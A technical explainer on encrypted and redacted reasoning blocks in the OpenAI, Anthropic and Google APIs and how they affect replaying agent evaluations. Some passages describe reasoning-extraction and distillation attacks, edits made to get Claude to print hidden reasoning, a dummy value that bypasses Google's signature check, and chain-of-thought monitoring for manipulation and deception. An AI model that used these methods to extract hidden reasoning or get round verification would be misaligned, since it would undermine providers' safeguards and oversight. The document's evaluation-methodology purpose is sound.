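# Encrypted and redacted reasoning in model APIs, and what it does to the replay of agent evaluations

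## How a model's hidden reasoning travels between API calls

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a developer's program send text to a model and receive its output. The companies return the working as encrypted data that the developer cannot read, sometimes with a short, readable reasoning summary. The developer's program sends the encrypted data back with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier working. OpenAI calls the returned unit a reasoning item, Anthropic a thinking block and Google a thought signature. Here, *reasoning block* means any of the three, and *encrypted content* means the part that only the provider can decrypt.

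Chatbot users never see these blocks, because the company's app handles them. But the blocks matter a good deal to people who test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps. Testers usually want to be able to rerun parts of a test and to have a log that explains why the model acted as it did, but much of that explanation is encrypted.

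### Reasoning tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model produces while working through a problem. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The developer can see from the API how many there were but cannot read them, and pays for them at the price of ordinary output. They also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. OpenAI advises newcomers to keep at least 25,000 tokens free for reasoning and output together, since a model that hits its limit while still reasoning may return nothing visible, and the developer still pays.

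Current models reason between tool calls as well as at the start, so the hidden reasoning from a long run is split across many separate blocks.

### One task, many API calls

A model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The developer's program runs the tool, then sends a new API request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit or a refusal. In an agent evaluation, the harness is the program that runs the loop and writes the log.

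Google's *Thought signatures* works through an example in which a user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if the flight is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model has one tool for looking up flights and another for booking taxis.

| Request | What the program sends | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message and the tool definitions | A call to look up AA100, with reasoning block A |
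| 2 | All of request 1, the flight call with block A, and the result: delayed, departing at 12 PM | A call to book a taxi for 10 AM, with reasoning block B |
| 3 | All of request 2, the taxi call with block B, and the result: booking successful | A closing message to the user |

The two tool calls took three requests, each longer than the one before. A *step* is one model call and any tool results that follow it. A *turn* is everything from one user message to the model's finished answer. The taxi booking is one turn of three steps, the last of which has no tool result. Many agent evaluations consist of a single very long turn, in which the harness sends the task once and the model works until it finishes. If the model reasons at every step of a fifty-step run, the fiftieth request contains at least forty-nine earlier reasoning blocks.

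All this repetition is necessary because the model keeps nothing between calls and computes its output for request 2 only from what that request contains. Suppose the model worked out in the first step that the taxi should depend on the new departure time, not the scheduled one. It has that conclusion in the second step only if request 2 includes block A. Without the block, the history would show a flight lookup but not the plan behind it. Here the loss would hardly matter, since the model could work out the plan again from the user's message. It could matter much more in a long debugging task, because the earlier reasoning may contain explanations that the model considered and rejected, and these may appear nowhere else in the log.

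Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the whole tool loop as one interrupted response. Claude, Anthropic's model, pauses when it calls a tool and continues the same response when the result arrives, so the earlier reasoning has to be present. The API format obscures this a little because it labels tool results as user messages, although no user wrote them.

Tools that run on the provider's own servers, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, are an exception to the one-request-per-step pattern. A single request can trigger several searches before the harness gets anything back.

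### Who keeps the history

In *stateless mode*, the provider stores nothing and the client (the developer's program, or the harness) sends the whole history with each call. Anthropic's Messages API always requires the full history, according to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*. The client therefore controls the visible history, and according to the primer, a developer can write earlier assistant messages that Claude never produced. Developers cannot write reasoning blocks, however, because the API verifies that Claude generated them.

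OpenAI supports stateless requests too, but it can also store the conversation on its servers. The client then sends only the new material and an identifier for the previous response or a stored conversation. According to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, the company saves responses for 30 days by default, but developers can turn this off. Items attached to a stored conversation are not subject to the 30-day limit. When the client relies on this storage, OpenAI assembles the history. The model still has no memory between requests, and OpenAI bills all earlier input tokens in the chain each time the client adds to it.

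In either mode, what the model receives can differ from what the client sends, because the provider may leave some reasoning blocks out of the model's context. It may do this, for instance, when the blocks belong to an earlier turn or a different model. *Carried reasoning* is the reasoning from earlier calls that is in the model's context when it produces its next output.

### Why the reasoning leaves the provider's servers

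Providers give customers an encrypted copy of a model's hidden reasoning so that it can be reused even when the provider stores nothing. If the provider stores the conversation, it can look up the reasoning itself, and the customer doesn't need a copy. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) introduced encrypted reasoning items for organisations that use its API under an arrangement called zero data retention, so that they could reuse reasoning across requests without OpenAI storing any of it. OpenAI's API reference gives the same purpose and also applies it to anyone who turns storage off.

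Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's account of examining these blocks, adds tool loops and conversations that the client manages itself. In each of these cases, the client has to carry the transcript forward. Encryption lets the client store the hidden reasoning for the provider as well, without being able to read or alter it. When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts it and restores the reasoning to the model's context.

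A provider could avoid this arrangement by discarding the reasoning after each call and letting the model start afresh. But according to OpenAI's 2025 announcement, reusing reasoning between tool calls improves the model's performance and lowers cost by reducing the number of tokens it needs. The announcement gives no figures for either effect.

### Why providers hide it

OpenAI explained why it hides raw reasoning in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Its main argument was that a company able to read a model's chain of thought, the usual name for its written-out reasoning, might catch the model manipulating a user. That works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. Because the resulting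 reasoning may contain things the company does not want to show the public, it showed users a summary instead. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. The monitoring argument alone would allow OpenAI to show raw reasoning to an outside evaluator, but competitive advantage is harder to reconcile with doing so.

The reason providers now stress most is *distillation*, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission, and acquire abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million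 exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of this activity targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces the kind of text that the API withholds. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Just Security reported that, in the same month, OpenAI and Google disclosed extraction attempts against their own models.

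Anthropic made the attributions itself, based on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Encrypting the reasoning makes one valuable kind of training data harder to get, but Anthropic's breakdown suggests that this protection is limited. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted coding and tool use, much of which a model shows in its ordinary, unencrypted output.

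Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* also notes that reasoning blocks can contain private information that someone inspecting a transcript cannot see. An evaluator who publishes a log with its blocks intact cannot know what is in them. For some recent Claude models, Anthropic now ties each block to the account that created it, partly so that a leaked transcript does not expose the reasoning inside.

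### From o1 to the rules of 2026

Anthropic at first took the opposite course from OpenAI, releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with its raw thinking visible. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) called the visible thinking a research preview. The company hoped that users would trust answers more if they could watch the model reach them, and its researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. In rare cases, Anthropic encrypted parts of the thinking that touched on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks. Its API now puts reasoning withheld on safety grounds in a *redacted thinking block*, which contains encrypted data and no readable text. *Claude's extended thinking* also warned that attackers might study visible reasoning to find ways around the model's safeguards, and that models very often act on factors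 their written reasoning never mentions. Even a fully readable log would therefore have been incomplete evidence of why a model did something.

The period of open display was short. OpenAI added encrypted reasoning items and reasoning summaries to its API on 21 May 2025. A day later Anthropic launched Claude 4 and also moved to summaries (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). The change was mild at first. Anthropic said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need summarising, and that customers who wanted the raw text could ask its sales team. According to Anthropic's current documentation, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and its newer models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. In 2026 the restrictions extended to the reasoning blocks that developers send back. Anthropic had found that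 a user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside a block by editing the conversation before it. Several Claude models now reject or ignore a block if anything before it has changed. For most of these models the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account. OpenAI has a comparable rule from GPT-6.2 onwards.

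Evaluators also edit histories, for reasons unrelated to distillation. If the taxi booking had been part of a test, its log might contain two tool calls, two results, a closing message and, if the harness kept them, two strings of ciphertext. An evaluator might want to restart the run from the second step with the user's request reworded, and the provider might then refuse block A. If the taxi had come at the wrong hour, the evaluator would want to know how the model had reasoned before booking it, but only the provider can read that reasoning. For any such run, an evaluator therefore needs to know what the log recorded, what someone can run again, and what anyone outside the provider can check about the reasoning between the recorded steps.

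## What the three APIs return and what must be sent back

Most public knowledge of reasoning blocks comes from the developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The documentation is good evidence of how the companies intend their APIs to behave, but it does not show what their servers do. A developer can test some of the rules, for instance by leaving out a block and seeing whether the API returns an error, but nobody outside the company can watch the server decrypt a block and place the reasoning in the model's context. Many of the pages are undated, and the companies revise them as new models appear, so the current rules may not be the ones that applied to a run six months ago.

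The examples below reuse the flight and taxi task. In each, the model has just called a tool to get the status of flight AA100, and the harness is about to send back the result. Real encrypted strings are much longer than the ones shown.

### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's main interface for reasoning models is the Responses API, which returns a list of items. Reasoning and tool calls are separate items in that list. In stateless mode, the first response might look like this:

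```
"output": [
  { "type": "reasoning",
    "id": "rs_01",
    "summary": [],                       // empty unless the developer asks for one
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAB..." },  // block A
  { "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_01",
    "name": "check_flight",
    "arguments": "{\"flight\": \"AA100\"}" }
]
```

The harness runs the lookup and sends a second request:

```
"store": false,
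"input": [
  { ... },    // the user's message
  { ... },    // the reasoning item, unchanged
  { ... },    // the function call, unchanged
  { "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_01",
    "output": "delayed, now leaving at 12 PM" }
]
```

According to OpenAI, its API now returns the `encrypted_content` field by default in stateless mode. Developers previously had to request it through the `include` setting, which the API still accepts. An older stateless harness that didn't request the field would have had no reasoning to send back.

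The readable summary is still optional. A developer who sets `summary` to `auto` gets the most detailed summary available for the model, though OpenAI may want to verify the organisation first for its latest models. Because the summary comes with the response, an evaluator has to request it before the run.

If the client manages the history, it must send the original input and every output item from each response, not just the reasoning, in the original order, with new items at the end. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, assistant messages can carry a label called `phase`, which separates interim commentary from the final answer. If the harness loses this label, the model may mistake its own opening remark for the final answer and stop early, which would look like giving up in the evaluation results.

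A developer can also change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation by adding a `configuration_update` item to the history. A client that manages its own history has to replay that item in its original position. The response still shows the request-level effort, not the updated one, so a log that copies only that value will be wrong from that point on.

If OpenAI stores the conversation, the harness can avoid all this by sending the tool result with the first response's identifier as `previous_response_id`. But OpenAI documents returning encrypted content by default only for stateless mode, so a log from a stored conversation may contain an identifier instead of the ciphertext.

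Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, does not support tool calls with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone testing those models as agents with their own tools has to use the Responses API.

### Current turn or all turns

On models that support it, the `reasoning.context` setting controls whether the model receives reasoning from earlier turns. With `current_turn`, the model receives reasoning only from the turn in progress. The request can still include older reasoning items, but the service leaves them out of the model's context. With `all_turns`, the model also receives any compatible reasoning still available from earlier turns. If the developer omits the setting or chooses `auto`, the model's default applies.

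That default is `current_turn` for models before GPT-5.6 and `all_turns` for the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol as supporting `all_turns` but does not explicitly state the default for the GPT-6 models. Evaluators can check the `reasoning.context` field in each response, which contains the mode that took effect.

The two modes are equivalent when an agent run is one long turn, because there are no earlier turns to draw on. They differ once the harness sends a second user message, as many tests do, for example to simulate a customer's reply or to tell the model to continue after it stops too early. Suppose the user in the taxi example answers the closing message by asking for a 9 AM pickup instead. With default settings, GPT-5.5's context would include both tool calls and both results but neither reasoning block, while GPT-5.6's would include the reasoning blocks too.

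A comparison of those two models on a multi-turn test therefore changes both the model and the amount of reasoning carried over. An evaluator can remove the second difference by setting GPT-5.6 to `current_turn`.

The reported mode shows which rule the API applied, but it does not list the reasoning items the model received. OpenAI notes that the setting cannot create reasoning that is missing from the history. A harness that had discarded every reasoning item could presumably still get `all_turns` in the response.

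### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Anthropic's Messages API returns a message made up of content blocks. The same first step would look like this on a recent Claude model with default settings:

```
"content": [
  { "type": "thinking",
    "thinking": "",               // room for a summary, empty by default
    "signature": "EosnCk..." },   // block A, the full reasoning in encrypted form
  { "type": "tool_use",
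    "id": "toolu_01",
    "name": "check_flight",
    "input": { "flight": "AA100" } }
]
```

The next request has the same shape as OpenAI's:

```
"messages": [
  { ... },    // the user's message
  { ... },    // Claude's message with both blocks unchanged
  { ... }     // a message holding the tool_result for toolu_01
]
```

Anthropic's `signature` field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, as well as proof that Claude produced the block. The name is a little misleading, because a digital signature is normally a short string that only proves who produced a piece of data. The adjacent `thinking` field holds at most a summary, which a different model writes and the reasoning model never receives.

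The developer controls the readable part with the `display` setting. The value `summarized` returns the summary, and `omitted` returns an empty field. A third value, `updates`, is in beta and returns only the short progress notes described below. According to Anthropic, `summarized` is the default for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and `omitted` is the default for newer models. A harness that never sets `display` would therefore log summaries from Opus 4.6 and empty strings from Opus 4.7, and would get no error.

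Hiding the summary only lets the visible answer start streaming sooner, which matters little in most evaluations. It does not affect the model or the bill.

When a client sends back an omitted block, the server rebuilds the original reasoning from the `signature` and ignores any text in the `thinking` field. An evaluator who typed different reasoning into the empty field to see how Claude would act on it would change the log but not Claude's context. Asking for the reasoning in the answer may not work either, because on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. An old test prompt that tells the model to show all its thinking could therefore start to produce refusals, which a scoring script might count as failures.

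### Progress updates

Some recent Claude models write a brief note before a tool call, which Anthropic calls a progress update, about what they just found and what they will do next. These notes are meant for a person watching the agent, but they arrive in `thinking` blocks with their own signatures, just like reasoning.

Under `summarized`, the `thinking` blocks for reasoning and for progress updates both contain text, and nothing distinguishes them. Under `updates`, only the progress updates contain text. The ambiguity under `summarized` matters in a test of deception, because an evaluator who finds Claude giving a sensible reason for a tool call cannot be sure whether the text summarises private reasoning or a message that Claude wrote for an audience.

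The text of a progress update is also a summary, normally a sentence or two long, but Claude gets the full note back when the harness returns the block. The notes are not a reliable running record, because Claude can skip them before any tool call. According to Anthropic, the models also write fewer at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, where an evaluator would most want them.

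### What Anthropic requires back

Within a turn that uses tools, the client must return every thinking block complete and unmodified. Consecutive thinking blocks in the latest assistant message must match what the model generated, so the client cannot reorder or drop any of them. Anthropic recommends sending all thinking blocks across turns, but outside tool use the client may omit those from earlier turns. It may not remove a block between two that it keeps.

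The API then shows Claude some or all of the blocks, depending on the model. By default, it keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns for Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. For older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, it keeps reasoning only for the turn in progress and strips it when the next user message arrives. Developers can override either default with a context-editing setting.

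In Claude's adaptive mode, the model decides how much to think and may return no thinking block if the request is easy. The block can also be missing because of a settings conflict. If a client switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, the API turns thinking off for that request without returning an error, and may also strip thinking blocks from the history. Anthropic advises developers to confirm that thinking was active by looking for thinking blocks in the response, but a missing block doesn't show which of these causes applies.

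### Redacted thinking blocks

In the API's response, reasoning that Anthropic has withheld on safety grounds looks like this:

```
{ "type": "redacted_thinking",
  "data": "EmwKAh..." }     // encrypted, with no field for readable text
```

With the `omitted` setting, the API returns an ordinary `thinking` block whose text field is empty. A redacted block has its own type and keeps its encrypted content in `data`, not `signature`. The client has to return both kinds during tool use.

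A common filter in harness code can drop redacted blocks. To rebuild the conversation, a harness might copy only the blocks in Claude's response whose type is `text`, `tool_use` or `thinking`, a list that looks complete to a programmer who has never seen a redacted block. When a redacted block arrives, the code skips it without raising an error, and the next request lacks part of the reasoning. Anthropic warns developers about filtering on `thinking` alone for this reason. If the harness writes its log from the same filtered list, the log also loses the only sign that Anthropic withheld something at that step, and safety evaluators would probably be interested in those steps.

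It is unclear how often current models return redacted blocks. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and a March 2026 copy of its *Thinking encryption* page says that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces redacted blocks and that Claude 4 models do not. Anthropic's own page says the API "might return" them and does not limit this to particular models. That page covers Claude Fable 5.2, so its current text dates from about November 2026. The two pages could both be right, since AWS's note is about Claude 4 and Anthropic's range now extends well beyond it, or one of them may be out of date.

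Supporting the extra type takes a harness author very little work, so it seems sensible to do so whichever page is right. AWS documents a test prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that triggers a redacted block, so that developers can check their code. AWS also suggests that apps can filter out redacted blocks when they display reasoning to users, which is harmless as long as the blocks stay in the history sent back to the API.

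### Google's thought signatures

Google has two interfaces, and they package reasoning differently. The older one, `generateContent`, has no separate reasoning item. It attaches the encrypted content to some other part of the response, which in this example is the tool call:

```
"parts": [
  { "functionCall": {
      "name": "check_flight",
      "args": { "flight": "AA100" } },
    "thoughtSignature": "CsAB..." }    // block A, a field beside the call
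]
```

The next request returns that part whole:

```
"contents": [
  { ... },    // the user's message
  { ... },    // the function call with its signature still attached
  { ... }     // the functionResponse with the flight's status
]
```

The signature is a field on the tool call, so software that saves only the tool's name and arguments will lose it. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described an agent that crashed during multi-turn tool use. The agent used Google's own agent framework to store sessions in a database. When it reloaded its history, the API rejected the request because a signature was missing. The user suspected that the framework had stripped the signatures before saving. This is one user's diagnosis, but an evaluation log without the signatures would fail in the same way when someone tried to continue from it.

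In Google's API, each tool call has a signature when the model makes several in sequence, but only the first has one when it makes them in parallel. For example, if asked for the weather in Paris and London, Gemini might return two calls in one response, with a signature only on the Paris call. The lack of a signature on the London call is expected. The harness must send back both calls and then both results, because interleaving them causes an error.

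A response without a tool call may carry a signature on its last part. In a streamed response, that part can have empty text, so a harness that discards empty parts would lose the signature. Google also tells developers not to merge a signed part with an unsigned one, because the signature's position matters, and not to merge two signed parts.

Google's official client libraries handle all this as long as the developer appends the model's whole response to the history. The risk is greater for harnesses that convert every provider's output into their own common format.

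### What Google checks

Google began enforcing the return of signatures with Gemini 3, as its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* announced. Returning them is optional for Gemini 2.5 models. The API checks only the current turn, which starts at the most recent user message with ordinary content, such as text. The first tool call in each step of that turn must have its signature, or the API rejects the request as malformed with a 400 error. The API does not strictly check signatures on text, but leaving them out may reduce the quality of the model's work.

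Google documents a way around the check for developers who need to include a tool call that Gemini never made, for example when moving a conversation from another company's model. They can put either of two dummy values in the signature field. Google's documentation for cloud customers describes one of them, `skip_thought_signature_validator`, as a last resort that harms performance. An evaluator could use this value to restart a run from an edited or invented history, but the model would have no earlier reasoning behind the call.

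The absence of an error is therefore weak evidence that reasoning carried over. If a harness filled every signature field with the dummy value, its requests would pass validation. A reader could easily spot the substitution in the log, but only if the log kept that field.

The lack of checks on earlier turns has mattered more since Gemini 3.5 Flash. Previously, `generateContent` removed reasoning from earlier turns before passing the history to the model, so a missing signature from an old turn made no difference. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the model now uses reasoning from all earlier turns if the signatures are there. A harness that drops them still gets no error, but the model has less to work from. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises developers to include the full context of earlier turns or omit it entirely, because partial context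 can make the model perform worse.

Google wrote these signature rules for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, and they may not hold unchanged for Gemini 4.

### Google's newer interface

Google now recommends a second interface, the Interactions API, for new projects. It became generally available in June 2026, according to Google's *Interactions API*, which describes `generateContent` as legacy but fully supported. The newer interface records reasoning in separate entries of type `thought`. Each entry always has an encrypted `signature` and may have a readable `summary`, which developers request through the `thinking_summaries` setting. Even when requested, the summary can be empty if the model reasoned very little.

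By default, Google stores the conversation and handles the signatures, so the client sends only the new input and a `previous_interaction_id`. In stateless mode, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the client must resend every thought entry exactly as it arrived, even after switching to a different Gemini model. Google's servers determine what the new model can use.

In the stored mode, Google keeps interactions for 55 days on paid accounts and one day on free ones, so an evaluator who relies on Google's copy of a run has to retrieve it within that time. The identifier carries over only the conversation, so the client has to send the system instruction, the tool definitions and settings such as the thinking level again with each request. A harness that sent the system instruction only once would run every later step without it, although the stored conversation would look complete.

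### The rules side by side

This applies to models whose providers keep the reasoning secret. An open-weight model's trained parameters are available to download, so anyone who runs one can read every token it generates. Services that host such models commonly return the reasoning as plain text.

The table below lists the documented rules for the closed models. Its last column assumes that the client returned the blocks and the provider accepted them. Whether the provider accepts them depends on the model, the account and any edits to the history.

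| API | Readable text | Encrypted content | What the client must return | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | Summary on request | `encrypted_content` in each reasoning item, by default in stateless mode | All output items in order, or a `previous_response_id` | Left out before GPT-5.6; included for the GPT-5.6 family |
| Anthropic, Messages | Summary by default up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; on request for newer models | `signature`, or `data` in a redacted thinking block | All thinking and redacted blocks in a tool-use turn; recommended across turns | Included for Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and Fable and Mythos models; otherwise left out |
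| Google, `generateContent` | Summary on request | `thoughtSignature` on a tool call or other part | For Gemini 3, the signature on the first tool call in each step of the current turn; recommended for text | Included from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Google, Interactions | Summary on request | `signature` in each thought entry | Nothing beyond an identifier in stored mode; all thought entries in stateless mode | Included |

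## When a provider drops or rejects earlier reasoning

Even if a harness returns every reasoning block unchanged, the model may not receive all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI tie each block to the circumstances in which the model produced it, such as the preceding conversation, the model and the customer's account. If these have changed, the API may reject the whole request or run the model without the block. A *dropped block* is one that the client sent back but the provider withheld from the model.

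A rejection is easier for an evaluator to handle than a drop, because the run stops and the error roughly indicates the cause. After a drop, the run continues and produces a score. Some drops are visible in the API response, but the evaluator has to infer others.

### One edited tool result

Suppose a harness has recorded the taxi task up to the point where the model asks for a taxi:

| Message | Content | Reasoning block |
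|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | None |
| 2 | The model's call to look up AA100 | A |
| 3 | The result: delayed, departing at 12 PM | None |
| 4 | The model's call to book a taxi for 10 AM | B |

An evaluator wants to know whether the model will notice a booking that no longer makes sense. They change the departure time in message 3 to 3 PM, leave message 4 unchanged, add a result confirming the 10 AM taxi, and send everything back.

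A block's *prefix* is everything that precedes it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the earlier messages. The edit to message 3 comes after block A, so block A's prefix is intact. Block B's prefix includes message 3, so block B fails a *prefix check*, in which the provider tests whether a returned block still has the same prefix as when the model produced it.

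| Model and account | What happens to block B |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, any account | The API rejects the request, or drops B if the client has asked for that |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, account created on or after 31 August 2026 | The same |
| The same four models, older account, default settings | The model receives B |
| GPT-6.2 models | The API drops B and reports it |
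| OpenAI models before GPT-6.2 | The edit alone does not cause a drop |

Replaying the run with block B and replaying it without B are different experiments, even though the visible messages are identical. If the API passes block B to the model, the model has its old reasoning, presumably about a noon flight, alongside a result that gives 3 PM. If the API drops B, the model has a 3 PM flight and its own unexplained request for a 10 AM taxi. A model might well find the mistake more easily in one case than in the other.

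### What Anthropic compares

Anthropic's check covers the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, tells developers that these should stay byte-for-byte identical between requests, apart from new messages at the end. Editing, reordering or deleting an earlier turn breaks the match for every block after it. So does updating a date in the system prompt, or adding a reminder to one request and removing it from the next. If the client supplies an image as a web address, the check compares the image itself, so the match breaks if the file changes but not if only its address does.

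An evaluator can fail the check without editing anything. Some agents get their tools from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. If the server's tool list changes during a run and the developer has not fixed the list in advance, the change counts as an edit for blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. It does not count as an edit for blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

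Clients can still add messages, change the effort level or output limit, remove old thinking blocks starting with the oldest, and let Anthropic's servers shorten the history. The server's own changes never fail the check, because it compares the conversation as the client sent it. Passing therefore shows that the client didn't change the prefix, but the model may still have received different text than when it produced the block.

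### Rejecting the request or dropping the block

When a block fails the prefix check, the API returns a 400 error by default. The client can instead set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, using a beta header (an extra line in the request that turns on a feature still in testing). The API then drops the mismatched block and every thinking block after it, and lists them in the response field `input_transformations`. In the taxi example, it would drop B and keep A. In a fifty-step run with an edit in the third step, it would drop nearly all the thinking blocks.

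Sending the same request again does not clear the error, and neither does fixing the harness if the stored history still contains the edit. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* gives two ways to continue. The client can turn on `drop_block` for the retry and all later requests, or it can remove the block named in the error and every thinking and redacted thinking block after it, and keep them out of later requests. Either way, the model works without that reasoning for the rest of the conversation.

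Two errors with different causes both begin by describing the block's `signature` as invalid. If the error message also describes the block as "bound to a different conversation", the prefix has changed. Otherwise, the encrypted string itself is damaged, perhaps because the harness cut it short to save space in the log, and `drop_block` will not help. The longer error message sometimes includes what changed, such as the tool list or the first conversation message that differs. A harness that logs only the error code would lose that information.

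### Accounts created before and after 31 August

The account's age matters because Anthropic introduced the check in stages, starting with new accounts, where distillation-related abuse was most concentrated. The September migration guide announced that the check would apply to everyone on future models, and it now does on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

With the other four models, the API records a mismatch on an older account but does nothing about it unless the client sets `prefix_mismatch_behavior`. Two research groups could therefore run the same harness on Opus 5.5, make the same edit and get different results only because one opened its account in July and the other in October. A paper reporting the model, prompts and settings would not normally include the account's opening date.

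Anthropic points out that people who write evaluation software for others probably have old accounts, so an edit to the history that works for them may fail for a new user. They can test for this from any account by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior`, which opts the request into the check. With the value `error`, an automated test fails as soon as the harness changes its history. The token-counting endpoint also runs the check, so a developer could test a stored history without having the model continue it.

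OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to several providers, warns that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers already return the error, and the others could start at any time. OpenRouter passes the error through to the client and drops blocks only if the client asks. An evaluator who uses a gateway would need to record which provider served each call, as well as the model.

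The documentation is also inconsistent about Mythos 5.1. The September guide exempted it from the check. Anthropic's current page on preserved thinking, the company's name for these rules, lists it as covered, but the help-centre table of affected models and accounts leaves it out. Sending a test request is probably the best way to find out how a particular account behaves.

### Changing models

A model can use reasoning from some other models, but not all. Anthropic's models can generally use reasoning from older or less capable models, but not from newer or more capable ones.

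| Claude model that continues the conversation | Whose reasoning blocks it can use |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Only one another's |
| Opus 5 | Its own and those of the models above |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Each other's, and those of Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and the models in the first row |
| Fable 5.1 | Its own, and those of Mythos 5.1, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and earlier models |
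| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Each other's, and those of all the other models named here, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

No other model can use reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The guide for those two models describes sharing only on Anthropic's own API and one of the two ways of using Claude on Google Cloud, so evaluators on other platforms can't assume that reasoning carries over.

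If a model is incompatible with earlier reasoning blocks, the API drops them from that request, and the model answers without them. This never causes an error, and the API does not charge for the dropped blocks. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back, Fable 5.1 can use its old blocks again as long as the client has kept them. Dropping them in between does not count as a change to the prefix.

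Evaluators may not have chosen to switch models. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers, separate systems that can decline a request, and a developer can set another model to take over when they do. The permitted replacements are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and neither can use Fable 5.2's reasoning. In a test of hacking or biology skills, where such refusals are likely, an older model could end up doing the hardest steps without Fable 5.2's plan. If the harness logs only the model it requested, the result would look like a weakness in Fable 5.2.

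An edit can also cause a rejection long after it was made. Suppose a harness on an older account changes a tool result during a Fable 5.1 run, and the run continues normally. If the evaluator later continues the conversation on Fable 5.2, the API may reject it because of the old edit.

### Changing accounts

Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, on AWS or on Google Cloud. In any other account, the API drops the blocks without returning an error.

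An account means the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for using AI models), and the Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. If a university group gives its logs to an outside auditor, the auditor receives the ciphertext but can't use it from their own account. Anthropic advises customers to replay stored conversations through the account that produced them.

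According to Anthropic, the API can also leave out a reasoning block that another account produced if that account is "no longer in good standing". The request still succeeds, but the model answers without the reasoning. This rule covers requests to a wider range of models, including all Fable and Mythos models and Opus 5. An evaluator who inherits logs from a contractor could lose access to the reasoning because of something the contractor did in an unrelated project.

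### OpenAI's five reasons

OpenAI reports dropped reasoning items in a field with the same name, `input_transformations`, and gives one of five reasons:

| Reason | When the API drops the item | Models |
|---|---|---|
| `prefix_mismatch` | The client has inserted or edited something before it | GPT-6.2 and later |
| `end_user_mismatch` | The request has a different `safety_identifier` from the one that created the item | GPT-6.2 and later |
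| `model_mismatch` | The conversation has moved to another model family, or to a less capable model in the same family | Not limited to GPT-6.2 |
| `organization_mismatch` | The item comes from another organisation, or from a different user in another workspace | Not limited to GPT-6.2 |
| `turn_boundary` | The item comes from an earlier turn and the model uses reasoning only from the current one | Depends on the model and the `reasoning.context` setting |

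The `turn_boundary` reason usually means the API is working as configured, so an evaluator who counts every entry in `input_transformations` as a fault would get many false alarms on older models.

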